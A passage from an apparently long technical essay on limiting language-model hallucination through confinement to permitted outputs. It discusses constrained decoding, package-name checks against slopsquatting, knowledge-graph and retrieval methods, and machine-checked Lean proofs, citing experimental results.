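The remaining errors are also harder to notice, because a wrong dose looks normal if it is in the table and tends to look odd if it isn't. Suppose nurses catch 90% of unlisted doses and 50% of wrong listed ones. Without confinement, 2.6% of answers are wrong and uncaught (0.6% unlisted and 2% listed). In the more favourable blocking case the figure is about 2.1%, so confinement reduces uncaught errors by only 18%, although it reduces total errors by 57%.

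### A system that never hallucinates

Kalai and colleagues give an example of a system that never hallucinates. It answers from a fixed database and, in its full version, uses a calculator for well-formed sums such as "3+8". This system meets the condition exactly, because for each input A(x) contains either one correct answer or an abstention.

Answering only stored questions limits coverage. If the database stores only "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", someone who asks which metal has the symbol Au gets no answer. A language model could greatly increase coverage by matching new wordings to stored questions, but the guarantee would not cover the matching. The model might mistake a question about a child's dose for the stored question about an adult's, and the system would then return a true sentence that answers the wrong question.

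The calculator is the more promising example. A short program can add any two numbers, even if nobody has stored the answer. The same is possible wherever a known rule computes the right answer, but few questions in medicine or law have such a rule.

Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects that nobody wants a machine that answers only what it has memorised. A machine told that 1+1=2 and x\*2=x+x should be able to work out 1\*2. The calculator can handle that example, but the general objection is stronger. In what Xu calls a closed world, the patterns in past data continue to hold, and more data can reduce errors. In an open world, a system faces unlimited situations and tasks that nobody defined in advance, so some of its generalisations will fail.

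Xu concludes from this that hallucination is inevitable in an open world. This only follows for systems that have to answer. Xu accepts that a model can avoid many errors by saying "I don't know", and rejects this as a general policy because it gives up generalisation. I think that judgement about what makes a system useful is right for a general assistant, but a hospital might be happy with a dosing tool that declines unfamiliar cases.

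As Xu notes, database logicians use "closed world" in another sense, for the assumption that any statement missing from the database is false. A confined system may treat a gap in its list as a negative answer only if that assumption holds. It holds for a register of company names if the law says that an unregistered company does not exist. Assuming it for allergies is unsafe, because a record that mentions no penicillin allergy may only mean that nobody asked, so the permitted answer should be "none recorded" rather than "none".

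### Choosing from a list

Confinement to a short list turns an open question into a multiple-choice one. Kalai and colleagues prove a minimum error rate for this situation, assuming that each question has exactly one right answer and that the model cannot abstain:

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt(G)

C is the smallest number of options on any question. The other term, opt(G), is the lowest error rate of any classifier in G. Each classifier in G accepts or rejects a single answer by comparing the model's probability for it with a threshold, as in the Is-It-Valid comparison. G includes every setting of the model's parameters and every threshold.

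| Options per question | opt(G) = 1% | opt(G) = 10% | opt(G) = 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 15% | 75% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 18% | 90% |

The model in the last column misjudges answers half the time, which is no better than a coin toss. It cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, so its minimum error rate is the same as for blind guessing.

To prove this, we pick the judge's threshold at random between 0 and 1, so that the judge accepts each answer with the probability the model assigns to it.

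1. The judge rejects the right answer with probability err, because err is the probability that the model puts on everything else.
2. The wrong answers share that same probability. There are at least C − 1 of them, so the judge accepts a randomly chosen one with probability at most err/(C − 1).
3. Each kind of mistake is possible on half of the test items, so the judge's average error rate is at most ½ × err × (1 + 1/(C − 1)), which equals ½ × err × C/(C − 1).
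4. At least one threshold does no worse than the average, so opt(G) cannot exceed this figure. Rearranging gives the bound.

The confinement in this theorem is already perfect, since the model puts all its probability on the listed options. The remaining errors arise because the model cannot always distinguish the right option from the others. The formula also has no miscalibration term, so poor calibration cannot bring a model's error rate below this minimum, as it can with the bound for birthdays.

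However, the theorem gives only a lower bound on the error rate, and that bound can be zero. Suppose a model always assigns 70% probability to the right option and 10% to each of three wrong ones. A 50% threshold separates right from wrong perfectly, so opt(G) is zero, but plain sampling still picks a wrong option 30% of the time. Greedy decoding would remove those errors. For a strong model on easy questions, the bound is therefore close to zero, and the actual error rate depends on decoding.

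### What training text cannot supply

Ensuring that A(x) lies inside V(x) requires knowing a good deal about V(x). *No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) proves that a system cannot, in general, learn this from accurate training text alone, even when it only has to choose between two candidate models.

In their simplest example, one model writes only about geology and another only about botany, while the training text covers only history and is entirely true. Suppose that one model's output is all true and the other's is all false. The training text is the same in either case. Whichever model the developer picks, all of its output could be false when the other model would have made no errors.

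Wu and colleagues call this example fairly pathological, because the data carry no information about the choice. Their main impossibility theorem addresses this by including true sentences on both subjects in the training text, half from each. In one world, everything the geology model can write is true, but only a sparse set of botany sentences is. In the other world, the reverse holds. The sparse set is still so much larger than the training set that the training sentences probably never repeat, and without repeats the data look the same in both worlds. For any selection rule, there is then a case in which it has a probability of more than one third of picking a model that is always wrong, although a nearly error-free model was available. More training text does not help, because the proof works for any sample size if the sparse set is made large enough.

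A learner that need not choose between given models can avoid falsehoods by repeating its training sentences, but then it never produces anything new. To get output that is both new and true, Wu and colleagues restrict the facts themselves by requiring the learner to know in advance that the true set of facts belongs to a family of candidate sets with finite VC dimension. This standard measure of a family's flexibility is the largest number of items that its sets can divide into "in" and "out" in every possible way.

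For example, suppose we know that the safe doses of a drug form one unbroken range, but not where the range starts or ends. Ranges have a VC dimension of 2, because a range can include either, both or neither of any two doses, but no range can include the lowest and highest of three doses while excluding the middle one. If the training data list 200, 350 and 400 mg as safe, every range that fits these data also contains 250 mg. A system can therefore output 250 mg without any risk of error, even though that dose is not in the training data. It cannot safely output 450 mg, because some ranges that fit the data exclude it.

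The general method works in the same way. It keeps every candidate set of facts that fits the training data, and then chooses the most informative model that puts at most a share ε of its output outside any of them. Since the true set is one of those candidates, the hallucination rate is at most ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model is also at least as informative as the source of the training data, provided that the number of examples is of the order of

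(d × log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

where d is the VC dimension. Reducing the tolerated hallucination rate tenfold takes somewhat more than ten times as much data.

All of this depends on the restriction being true. If the drug comes only in tablets of 200, 350 and 400 mg, 250 mg is not a valid answer, and no amount of training data of this kind would prevent the mistake. Nobody has a small family of candidate sets that is known to contain all the truths of medicine. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method is not computationally efficient and their findings are primarily conceptual.

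Another of their examples supports confinement more directly. Two sets of 100 sentences have one sentence in common, and only one of the sets is true. The training text contains only the shared sentence, so a learner that has to choose between a model for each set may pick one that is wrong 99% of the time. If the learner could instead restrict its output to the shared sentence, it would never be wrong.

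### Invented software packages

Software packages are a good real-world test of confinement because complete lists of them exist. A package is ready-made code that programmers install by name from a public registry. PyPI, the registry for Python, has about 857,000 names, and npm, the one for JavaScript, has about 4.2 million. Language models that write code sometimes name packages that do not exist. An attacker can register such a name and publish malware under it, which is known as slopsquatting.

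Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per mention but the lowest per response (2.2%), largely because it refused or gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models.

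A simple lookup exposes an invented name, but confinement can prevent the model from writing one. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restricts a model to names on the PyPI list whenever it writes an install command. It was tested on five open models, all older and smaller than those in Churilov's study. The models invented between 3% and 8% of the packages they recommended without the restriction, and none with it. The restriction guarantees this result only for the install commands that the system monitors, and only as far as the list is correct and complete.

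However, the list is the same whatever the user asks for, so A(x) hardly depends on x. For a task that three packages can handle, the list permits those three and more than 850,000 others. One of the five models, CodeLlama, recommended 1,514 packages with the restriction and 1,004 without it. All 1,514 existed, but the experiment did not measure whether they suited the task. The model's score on a general coding test stayed the same, which shows only that the restriction did not make its general coding worse.

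A package can exist and still be the wrong one in several ways. It may be a lookalike of the package the programmer needs. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) ran 300 prompts, many of them designed to provoke invented names, through a small open model, with a larger one as a fallback. Its detector flagged 179 package names, and 90 of them were on PyPI, so a lookup alone would have passed them. Not all of those 90 are errors, though. The classifier behind the flags relies mostly on the number of maintainers and on whether the package links to a GitHub page. Of the 90 flags, 36 were for "pil". Correct Python code refers to the popular Pillow package as PIL, so that name is a danger only if someone tries to install it.

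Attackers can also add names to the list. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) use the registry to train models not to invent packages. They warn that if an attacker registers an invented name, any check against the registry will accept it. This happens, but not often. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names had been registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware.

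A model may choose the right package but specify a version with known security flaws. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from the question site Stack Overflow. Among the tasks for which a model specified version numbers, 37% to 56% included at least one version with a publicly known security flaw. In most cases the flaw had become public before the model's training data ended. One of these versions, 41.0.3 of the cryptography package, installs without errors but has seven known flaws. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but supplying the versions from an outside source reduced the problem substantially.

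Finally, a package's owners may have abandoned it. According to *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025), deprecated packages often stay in the registry and install normally, so a programmer may not notice that nobody fixes the packages' bugs any more.

A company could deal with most of these problems by replacing the full registry with its own list of reviewed packages and versions. Liu and colleagues designed PackMonitor to accept such lists. A list of 500 reviewed packages would exclude nearly all lookalikes and malware, but also many packages that programmers need, and it would not show which of the 500 fits the task.

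### Writing the list, checking it and declining to answer

Someone has to write A(x) and keep it up to date. An outdated list blocks valid new entries and still permits old ones that have become wrong. Earlier versions of Churilov's study used package lists from 2025 and counted some real packages as inventions because they were newer than the lists. Checking the live registries, and no longer counting correct import names such as PIL as errors, lowered every model's measured rate by about a fifth. A system confined to the old lists could not have named those newer packages. For drug doses, permitting outdated entries is worse than blocking new ones, because the system could still give a dose that regulators have since lowered.

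A program also has to be able to check whether an output belongs to A(x). Spracklen and colleagues say this is possible for package registries, bibliographic databases, programming interface specifications and formal proof systems, but exclude open-ended factual claims. Developers can train a second model to judge such claims, but Xu points out that this model also has to generalise to unseen cases, so the problem moves from the generator to the detector. A second model therefore can't guarantee zero errors, but it could still reduce them substantially if the two models tend to fail on different cases.

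Lastly, the system has to be allowed to abstain, and it has to do so at the right times. Once a model under PackMonitor has begun to write a package name in an install command, it can finish only with a listed name, even if no listed package does the job. It would have to decline before that point. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that makes declining worthwhile. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects

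p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. If a hospital considers a wrong dose 999 times as bad as a right one is good, the model should answer only when it is more than 99.9% likely to be right. The rule works only if the model's estimate of p is accurate, including at that extreme.

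## Blocking disallowed tokens during generation

Constrained decoding is the most direct way to confine a model to a permitted set of outputs, A(x). At each step, a program sets the probability of every disallowed token to zero before the system picks the next one. This guarantees that every finished output belongs to A(x). To rule out hallucination, A(x) must also lie inside V(x), which depends on whoever wrote the list of permitted outputs.

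### From a list to a mask

For a list of entries, the procedure has five steps:

1. A program compiles the list into a trie, in which entries that begin the same way share a branch.
2. At each point in the answer, it looks up which tokens can still lead to an entry.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
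5. The system picks a token by its usual decoding rule, moves along that branch and returns to step 2, until it reaches the end of an entry.

*Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (Xu and Bouyarmane, 2026) uses a list with the entries "medical_billing", "medical_coding" and "medical_records". The table adds invented probabilities.

| Step | Permitted tokens | Before blocking | After blocking |
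| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "medical" | 30% | 100% |
| 2 | "_bill", "_cod", "_rec" | 20%, 5%, 15% | 50%, 12.5%, 37.5% |
| 3 (after "_bill") | "ing" | 90% | 100% |
| 4 | end marker | 95% | 100% |

The system outputs "medical_billing" half the time, although 60% of the model's probability at the second step was on tokens that fit none of the three entries. If most of that 60% was on "_claims", because the text concerned an insurance claim, the system still has to output one of the three entries. It could decline to choose among them only if the list also had an entry such as "none of these".

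No list can hold every possible invoice or computer program, so a developer instead writes a grammar, a set of rules for well-formed text. Grammars are commonly written for JSON, a format of labelled fields that programs use to exchange data. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes how a program turns the grammar into an automaton, which tracks the current position in the rules and blocks any token that cannot lead to a well-formed output. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), a parser reads the partial output after each token and returns the tokens that may follow. The method works with any autoregressive model and any decoding rule, but the program needs access to the probabilities of all tokens. Users of a closed model therefore depend on its provider to build in the feature, as the major providers now do.

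A grammar usually blocks far fewer false statements than a short list of allowed outputs does. If the grammar requires a number in the "dose" field, it allows every number, including wrong ones.

Token boundaries don't always match those of list entries or grammar units, which complicates the lookup. A model might write "medical" as one token or as "med" and "ical". *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that a mismatch between tokens and grammar units can significantly lower accuracy, and proposed an algorithm that intervenes as little as possible. Xu and Bouyarmane build their trie from single characters and work out in advance which tokens fit at each point.

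List size is no longer much of an obstacle. In the documentation that Xu and Bouyarmane consulted in early 2026, OpenAI accepted at most 1,000 entries, and Google's Gemini failed at about 120. Xu and Bouyarmane's own trie compiles in 30 to 67 milliseconds for lists of up to 100,000 entries, and each lookup takes less than a millionth of a second. *Vectorizing the Trie* (Su, Katsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube that confines a recommendation model to 20 million recent videos, using 0.25% of the computing time to do so. At these speeds, a developer can build a new list for every request, such as the doses approved for one drug in one age group, so that A(x) depends on x.

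### Permitted but wrong

Xu and Bouyarmane had six open models classify short texts from four datasets, each with between 42 and 150 categories. In all 24 combinations of model and dataset, every constrained output was a valid category. Without the constraint, at least 95% of outputs were valid in only 8 combinations. The researchers also varied whether the model reasoned in writing before answering, and the most accurate variant was a constrained one in 21 of the 24 combinations.

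Under the constraint, the models always choose a real category, but they often choose one that does not fit the text. Gemma3 12B, one of the stronger models, chose the wrong category for 17% of the requests in CLINC150, a set with 150 categories, when it answered directly under the constraint.

On customer questions to a bank, constraining the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, turned most of its invalid answers into valid but wrong ones. Without the constraint, 6.6% of its answers were valid and 4.8% were right. With it, 24.8% were right, but the share that were valid but wrong rose from about 2% to about 75%. Checking answers against the list of valid ones would have caught nearly all of the unconstrained model's errors, but it can't catch any made under the constraint because those answers are all on the list.

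Performance was even worse on the longest list. Xu and Bouyarmane confined a model to all 74,719 codes in the 2026 American edition of ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, and its accuracy was 0%. They attribute this to the limits of the model rather than the trie, and today's best models would probably do much better. But every code the model produced existed, so a hospital that checked only for that would have found no errors.

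Better models rarely produce the invalid outputs that the constraint blocks. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, compared eleven open models on five classification tasks. Excluding the two weakest, the other nine averaged 72.4% accuracy without the constraint and 72.3% with it. Gemma 4 31B produced an unusable label in 0.01% of its unconstrained answers, while about 20% of its answers were wrong in its most accurate setting. Roughly one error in 2,000 was therefore of the kind that blocking prevents.

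Confinement can help more when the list itself narrows down the answer. In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) used a separate list for each type of question, so that a question about an award could only be answered with an award. Llama-3.1-70B's F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of right answers it gives, rose from 32.3% to 46.0%. Part of this gain comes only from wording. For example, the unconstrained model got no credit for answering that the Washington Square Arch is made of "marble", because the expected answer was "Tuckahoe marble". Even with the list, the score is below 50%, and the remaining mistakes are omissions or real entities that are wrong for the question.

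A trie makes doubtful answers easier to spot, because a program can calculate the model's probability for every entry. Cook and Song measured how well such scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the right one has the higher score about 76% of the time, compared with 57% to 66% for methods that ask the model to state its confidence or sample it repeatedly, and 50% for chance. The scores are much better for ranking answers than as literal probabilities, since they differed from the actual accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average. A hospital could use them to decide which answers a nurse should check, but not to establish that an answer is 99.9% likely to be right.

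### Confining a model to a knowledge graph

Most questions do not come with a list of answers, but many concern facts in a database. A knowledge graph is a database of triples, such as (Danny Boyle, date of birth, 20 October 1956), which link into paths. In *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) confine a model to such paths.

The system first identifies the people, places and things in the question. It collects all paths in the graph within a few links of them, writes each path out as text and compiles the texts into a trie. A small model trained for this task then generates several paths, and blocking ensures that each one exists in the graph. After each path, the model writes a possible answer without constraint. A stronger general model reads all the paths and possible answers and writes the final answer, also without constraint.

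Luo and colleagues report zero hallucination, meaning that every generated path exists in the graph. In their example, Alice is married to Bob, and Bob is Charlie's father. A model could conclude from this that Alice is Charlie's mother. That conclusion can be false even if both facts are true, because Alice may be Charlie's stepmother.

*ReFactX* (Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system used 8 million triples from the knowledge graph Freebase and paths of up to two links. It also reports that on WebQSP, a set of fairly simple questions, the system found at least one right answer to 92.2% of questions, with an F1 score of 74.1%. So about 8% of questions got no right answer, even though the system had zero hallucination by its own definition.

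The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment with Graph-Constrained Reasoning on CWQ, a set of complex questions. Removing the path constraint hardly changed the accuracy of the answers, but among correctly answered questions, it sharply lowered the share whose paths existed in the graph. Much of the accuracy must therefore come from other sources, such as the models' own knowledge. The constraint still helps readers check the evidence, because without it a correct answer often comes with an invented path. However, the survey points out that a path can exist in the graph without answering the question.

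Pozzi and colleagues apply the same idea on a much larger scale. Their index holds 800 million facts from Wikidata, the knowledge base run by Wikipedia's parent foundation, and takes up 95 GB. The model reasons freely until it writes the command "Fact:". It can then produce only a fact in the index, after which it writes freely again. To find the birth date of the director of *Slumdog Millionaire*, it retrieves from the index the fact that Danny Boyle directed the film, and then his date of birth. The lookups add only 1.3% to the time needed to generate 4,000 tokens.

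The prompt tells the model to answer "I don't know" if it finds no supporting facts. The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B with the same prompt, calculated from the published accuracy and precision. The remaining questions got no answer.

| Question set | Alone: right | Alone: wrong | ReFactX: right | ReFactX: wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (linked facts) | 56.5% | 35.5% | 81.0% | 5.5% |
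| Mintaka (mixed) | 82.0% | 16.0% | 56.0% | 5.0% |
| WebQSP (mostly simple) | 80.5% | 17.5% | 63.5% | 11.0% |
| Bank (private company data) | 18% | 61% | 43% | 43% |

ReFactX reduced wrong answers on all four question sets. On Mintaka and WebQSP it also reduced correct answers, because the model left many more questions unanswered. Those two sets cover mostly well-known facts that the model could recall without help. The public sets had only 200 questions each, and the judge was Llama-3.3-70B itself, so small differences mean little.

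ReFactX failed most often on questions that need a complete set of facts. On Mintaka, Llama correctly answered 14.3% of superlative questions, such as which ice hockey team has won the most Stanley Cups, and 55.0% of counting questions. On the bank data, the two largest models each got fewer than 10% of the counting questions right. To count Danny Boyle's films, the model has to retrieve them one by one and stop only when it has them all. Each fact it retrieves is in the index, but the constraint doesn't prevent it from stopping too early.

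Facts in the index also have to start with information the model already has. If the index stores a fact as "film, director, person", a model that has only the person's name cannot use it to find the film. Pozzi and colleagues dealt with this in the bank data by adding a reversed copy of every fact.

Finally, a confined model can repeat any mistakes in its index. El Hamdani and colleagues found so many in Wikidata that they based their questions on YAGO instead, a cleaned-up version that leaves out about 28% of Wikidata's triples. In one of their examples, Wikidata lists "independent politician" as a political party.

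### The distortion from blocking one token at a time

Even with a perfect list of permitted answers, blocking can make the wrong entry more likely. The program blocks tokens that can't lead to a permitted answer, but it doesn't account for how likely the model is to reach a permitted answer after each remaining token.

Suppose an answer can start with token a or token b, with these invented probabilities:

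| | Token a | Token b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's probability for the token | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of a permitted ending after it | 1% | 90% |
| Probability of a permitted answer that starts with it | 0.9% | 9% |
| Correct share of permitted answers | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| Share under token-by-token blocking | 90% | 10% |

Both tokens can lead to a permitted answer, so the program blocks neither, and the system picks *a* 90% of the time. It then has to complete the answer with an ending to which the model assigned very low probability. Greedy decoding is no better, since it picks *a* every time.

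Suppose the permitted answers starting with b are right and those starting with a are wrong. The error rate would be 9% if the system drew whole answers and kept only the permitted ones, but it is 90% with token-by-token blocking. The earlier formula for the risk after blocking assumes that the system rescales the probabilities of whole answers, so it can greatly understate the risk of token-by-token blocking, a common shortcut.

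*Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with a shop that sells soccer gloves, used shirts and used soccer shoes. A customer asks for soccer shoes. The model starts with "soccer" 60% of the time and would nearly always continue with "shoes", but the shop has no new soccer shoes, so the only permitted continuation is "gloves". The customer gets soccer gloves 60% of the time, although without the constraint the model was more than five times as likely to choose used soccer shoes as soccer gloves.

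*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a purely mathematical example. A grammar permits 17 strings of five binary digits: 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. If a model assigns equal probability to all 32 five-digit strings, each permitted string should appear 1/17 of the time. Under blocking, 00000 appears half the time, because the first digit is 0 half the time and only one permitted string starts with 0.

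To remove the distortion, the program has to choose each token with a probability proportional to

p(token | text so far) × c(text so far, token)

where c is the chance that the model, if it continued freely, would finish with a permitted output. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) gives the name of this quantity as expected future grammaticality. In the example, c is 0.01 for a and 0.9 for b. Ordinary blocking in effect rounds c up to 1 whenever any permitted ending exists.

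For a short list, a program can avoid the problem completely by calculating and rescaling the probability of every entry. For a long list or a grammar, calculating c exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of an enormous number of endings. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls exact sampling intractable and lists several approximations. One, ASAp, estimates c from past samples and improves the estimates as it draws more. Other methods either start from a permitted output and repeatedly propose random changes, or develop many partial outputs in parallel and keep the more promising ones.

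Ye and colleagues use a simpler correction. Their system generates an answer with ordinary blocking and multiplies together the shares of probability on permitted tokens at each step. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to that product and otherwise tries again. In the example, it accepts 1% of answers that start with "a" and 90% of those that start with "b", which gives exactly the right proportions.

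This method generates answers repeatedly until one is permitted. The expected number of attempts is one divided by the model's total probability for permitted answers, or about 10 in the example. If that probability were one in a million, the system would need a million attempts on average. Ye and colleagues therefore cap the number. If every attempt fails, the system generates a fresh batch of the same size and picks one by weight. With a cap of four, the system generates about six answers on average, and the share that start with "a" falls from 90% to about 47%, still far from 9%.

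In their experiments, a cap of four was enough to help. When matching names in a text to some six million Wikipedia titles, one of two models had an average F1 score of 76.4% with no constraint, 76.8% with ordinary blocking and 80.0% with the correction. On another retrieval task, raising the cap from one to four increased the running time from 20 to 77 seconds. About a fifth of the matches were still wrong after the correction, which only restores the model's own probabilities among the permitted answers.

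The distortion matters less if the model would rarely leave the permitted set without blocking. Blocking never lowers the probability of a permitted answer, so if the model originally put 99% of its probability on permitted answers, the distortion can shift at most one percentage point from some of them to others. Showing the model the list in its prompt is therefore an easy precaution. Cook and Song did this, and their accuracy was 72.3% whether they blocked token by token or compared the probabilities of whole labels.

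Putting the list of allowed categories in the prompt doesn't always prevent the constraint from reducing accuracy. Xu and Bouyarmane did this, but on CLINC150 the constraint still lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 72.4% to 63.0% and Gemma3 12B's from 87.6% to 83.0%. Distortion is one possible cause, since many category names begin with the same words, but the experiment does not separate it from other causes.

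### Whether strict formats harm reasoning

Constraints may also affect how well a model works out its answer. If the system permits only the final answer, the model has to commit to one before writing any intermediate steps, like the models that began with "Yes" or "No" and then invented a justification. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. A rigid JSON template can force such a model to do its arithmetic while producing field names and quotation marks, which may lead to a correctly formatted but wrong answer.

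Researchers disagree about how much of the harm comes from blocking. Lee and colleagues tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing, with four output formats. For the six open models, they compared plain answers, answers in a requested format, and answers in the same format with blocking. The request alone lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and blocking lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed a significant effect before any blocking. Better decoding algorithms could therefore recover only a minor part of the loss.

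Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, scored no lower on average when the researchers requested a format without enforcing it. But when the system blocked tokens to enforce XML, a format for structured data, GPT-5.4-nano's score on mathematics problems fell by 59 points. Lee and colleagues treat this as a fault specific to that model, but a developer who relied on their general conclusion would have missed it.

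*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) attributes the differences to how close a task is to a model's limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, while a model from Anthropic's smaller Haiku line lost 36 points. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that Haiku 4.5 lost nothing, and suggests that the effect depends heavily on the task and the prompt. Developers who want to know how much a format hurts performance probably have to measure it on their own task.

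Researchers agree more about the remedy, which is to let the model reason freely and apply the format afterwards. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy either by letting the model think before answering or by having it answer in plain text and then reformat the answer in a second pass. When Qwen3-32B had to write in LaTeX, a typesetting language, the second pass reduced the loss in quality from 6.8 points to 0.5. In *Capacity, Not Format*, delaying the formatting recovered 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy for the weaker models.

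Xu and Bouyarmane used the same order with a trie, letting models write up to 300 tokens of reasoning before confining the answer to the list. On one task, sorting questions by type, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 41.6% to 63.1%. But it lowered the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, from 72.9% to 60.4%. The 300-token limit may have cut its reasoning short.

Free reasoning also narrows the guarantee, which covers only the tokens the system generates under the constraint. A false statement in the reasoning can lead the model to choose the wrong entry and can mislead anyone who reads it. A hospital could hide the reasoning and display only the permitted dose, but the nurse would then have no explanation to check.

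## Letting outside sources and programs supply or check the content

Constrained decoding limits what a model can write, but the model still produces the content. In other designs, the model only points to a passage for ordinary software to copy, writes a query for it to run, or proposes a proof for it to check. The software carries out these steps exactly, so most of the remaining errors are in the instructions the model gives it.

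### Copying passages word for word

Suppose a hospital divides its guidelines into 5,000 numbered passages. A nurse asks a question, the model replies with the number 212, and a program prints passage 212 word for word. The nurse reads only the guideline's text, so the model cannot alter a figure or invent a recommendation.

The audit in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* gives some idea of how many errors this could prevent. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European heart guidelines from memory, and a physician confirmed 59 distinct errors among the claims an automatic verifier had flagged.

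| Type of error | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong threshold, dose or other number | 25 |
| Recommendation too strong, too weak or reversed | 14 |
| Wrong class of recommendation or level of evidence | 8 |
| Correct statement applied to the wrong group of patients | 6 |
| Citation of a part of the guideline that does not contain the claim | 6 |

A program that copies a recommendation preserves its numbers, wording and grade, and can print its source. If the model always picked the relevant passage, copying would prevent all but the six errors about patient groups. Those six are harder to prevent, because a model that misjudges which patients a recommendation covers will probably pick the wrong passage too.

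How the developer divides the source text into passages also matters. If one passage gives a dose and the next halves it for patients over 80, printing only the first is accurate but dangerous for those patients. Longer passages keep a rule and its exceptions together, but they make it harder for a search program to find the relevant line.

Many questions also cannot be answered by a single passage. A patient with two conditions may need three recommendations and a judgement about how they interact. The guarantee does not cover any sentences the model writes to connect the passages.

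### Running queries and code

A database can compute answers that aren't written in any stored sentence. If a manager asks how many patients on warfarin the hospital admitted in March, the model translates the question into a query, and the database counts every matching row. The knowledge-graph system that retrieved facts one at a time was weak at counting, because the model could stop retrieving too early.

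But the query may correctly answer a different question from the one the manager asked. If it counts admissions instead of patients, a patient who came in twice counts twice, and the manager reads "131" when the hospital admitted 112 patients (both numbers are invented). It would help if a program, not the model, printed next to the result a description of what the query counted.

The same applies to calculations. If a drug's dose is 15 mg per kilogram and a child weighs 12 kg, a one-line program returns 180 mg every time. If the record gives the weight as 26.5 pounds and the model's program treats that as kilograms, the arithmetic is still exact, but the program returns about 398 mg.

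Developers can go further and prove that a program meets its specification. Writing in *Lean*, de Moura (2026), the chief architect of the Lean proof language, describes how a general-purpose AI with no special training for proofs converted the compression library zlib to Lean, then proved the code correct for every possible input. Such a proof covers only the properties in the specification. If the specification requires only that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, the proof doesn't limit how much memory the program uses.

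### Machine-checked proofs

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Given a theorem and a proof written in Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The kernel applies the same check whether a mathematician or a model wrote the proof.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of agents running on Anthropic's model Claude took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked version. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that this version contains 13 million lines of Lean, with about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

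The agents made many mistakes. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* prints excerpts from their reasoning. On the third day, one agent dropped its planned argument after another pointed out a wrong claim in it. On the eighth day, an agent noticed that a number it had misremembered didn't fit a formula, and corrected it. Agents also wrote several false intermediate statements, which other agents caught early. An uncaught false statement would have wasted time, but no agent could have proved it, so it could not have entered the finished proof.

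Without a checker, if each of the proof's 29,500 theorems had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, at least one would be wrong about 95% of the time. LeCun's exponential argument does not apply to this proof, because the kernel rejects each bad step before anything can depend on it.

An even larger project followed in October 2026, on the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. Its original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which produced a Lean version of 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

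The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published literature, along with many minor errors such as typos. The most substantial problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) uses a different route. Fallible agents with an exact checker therefore produced a formalization more reliable than the expert literature they worked from.

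### Why the generator can be unreliable

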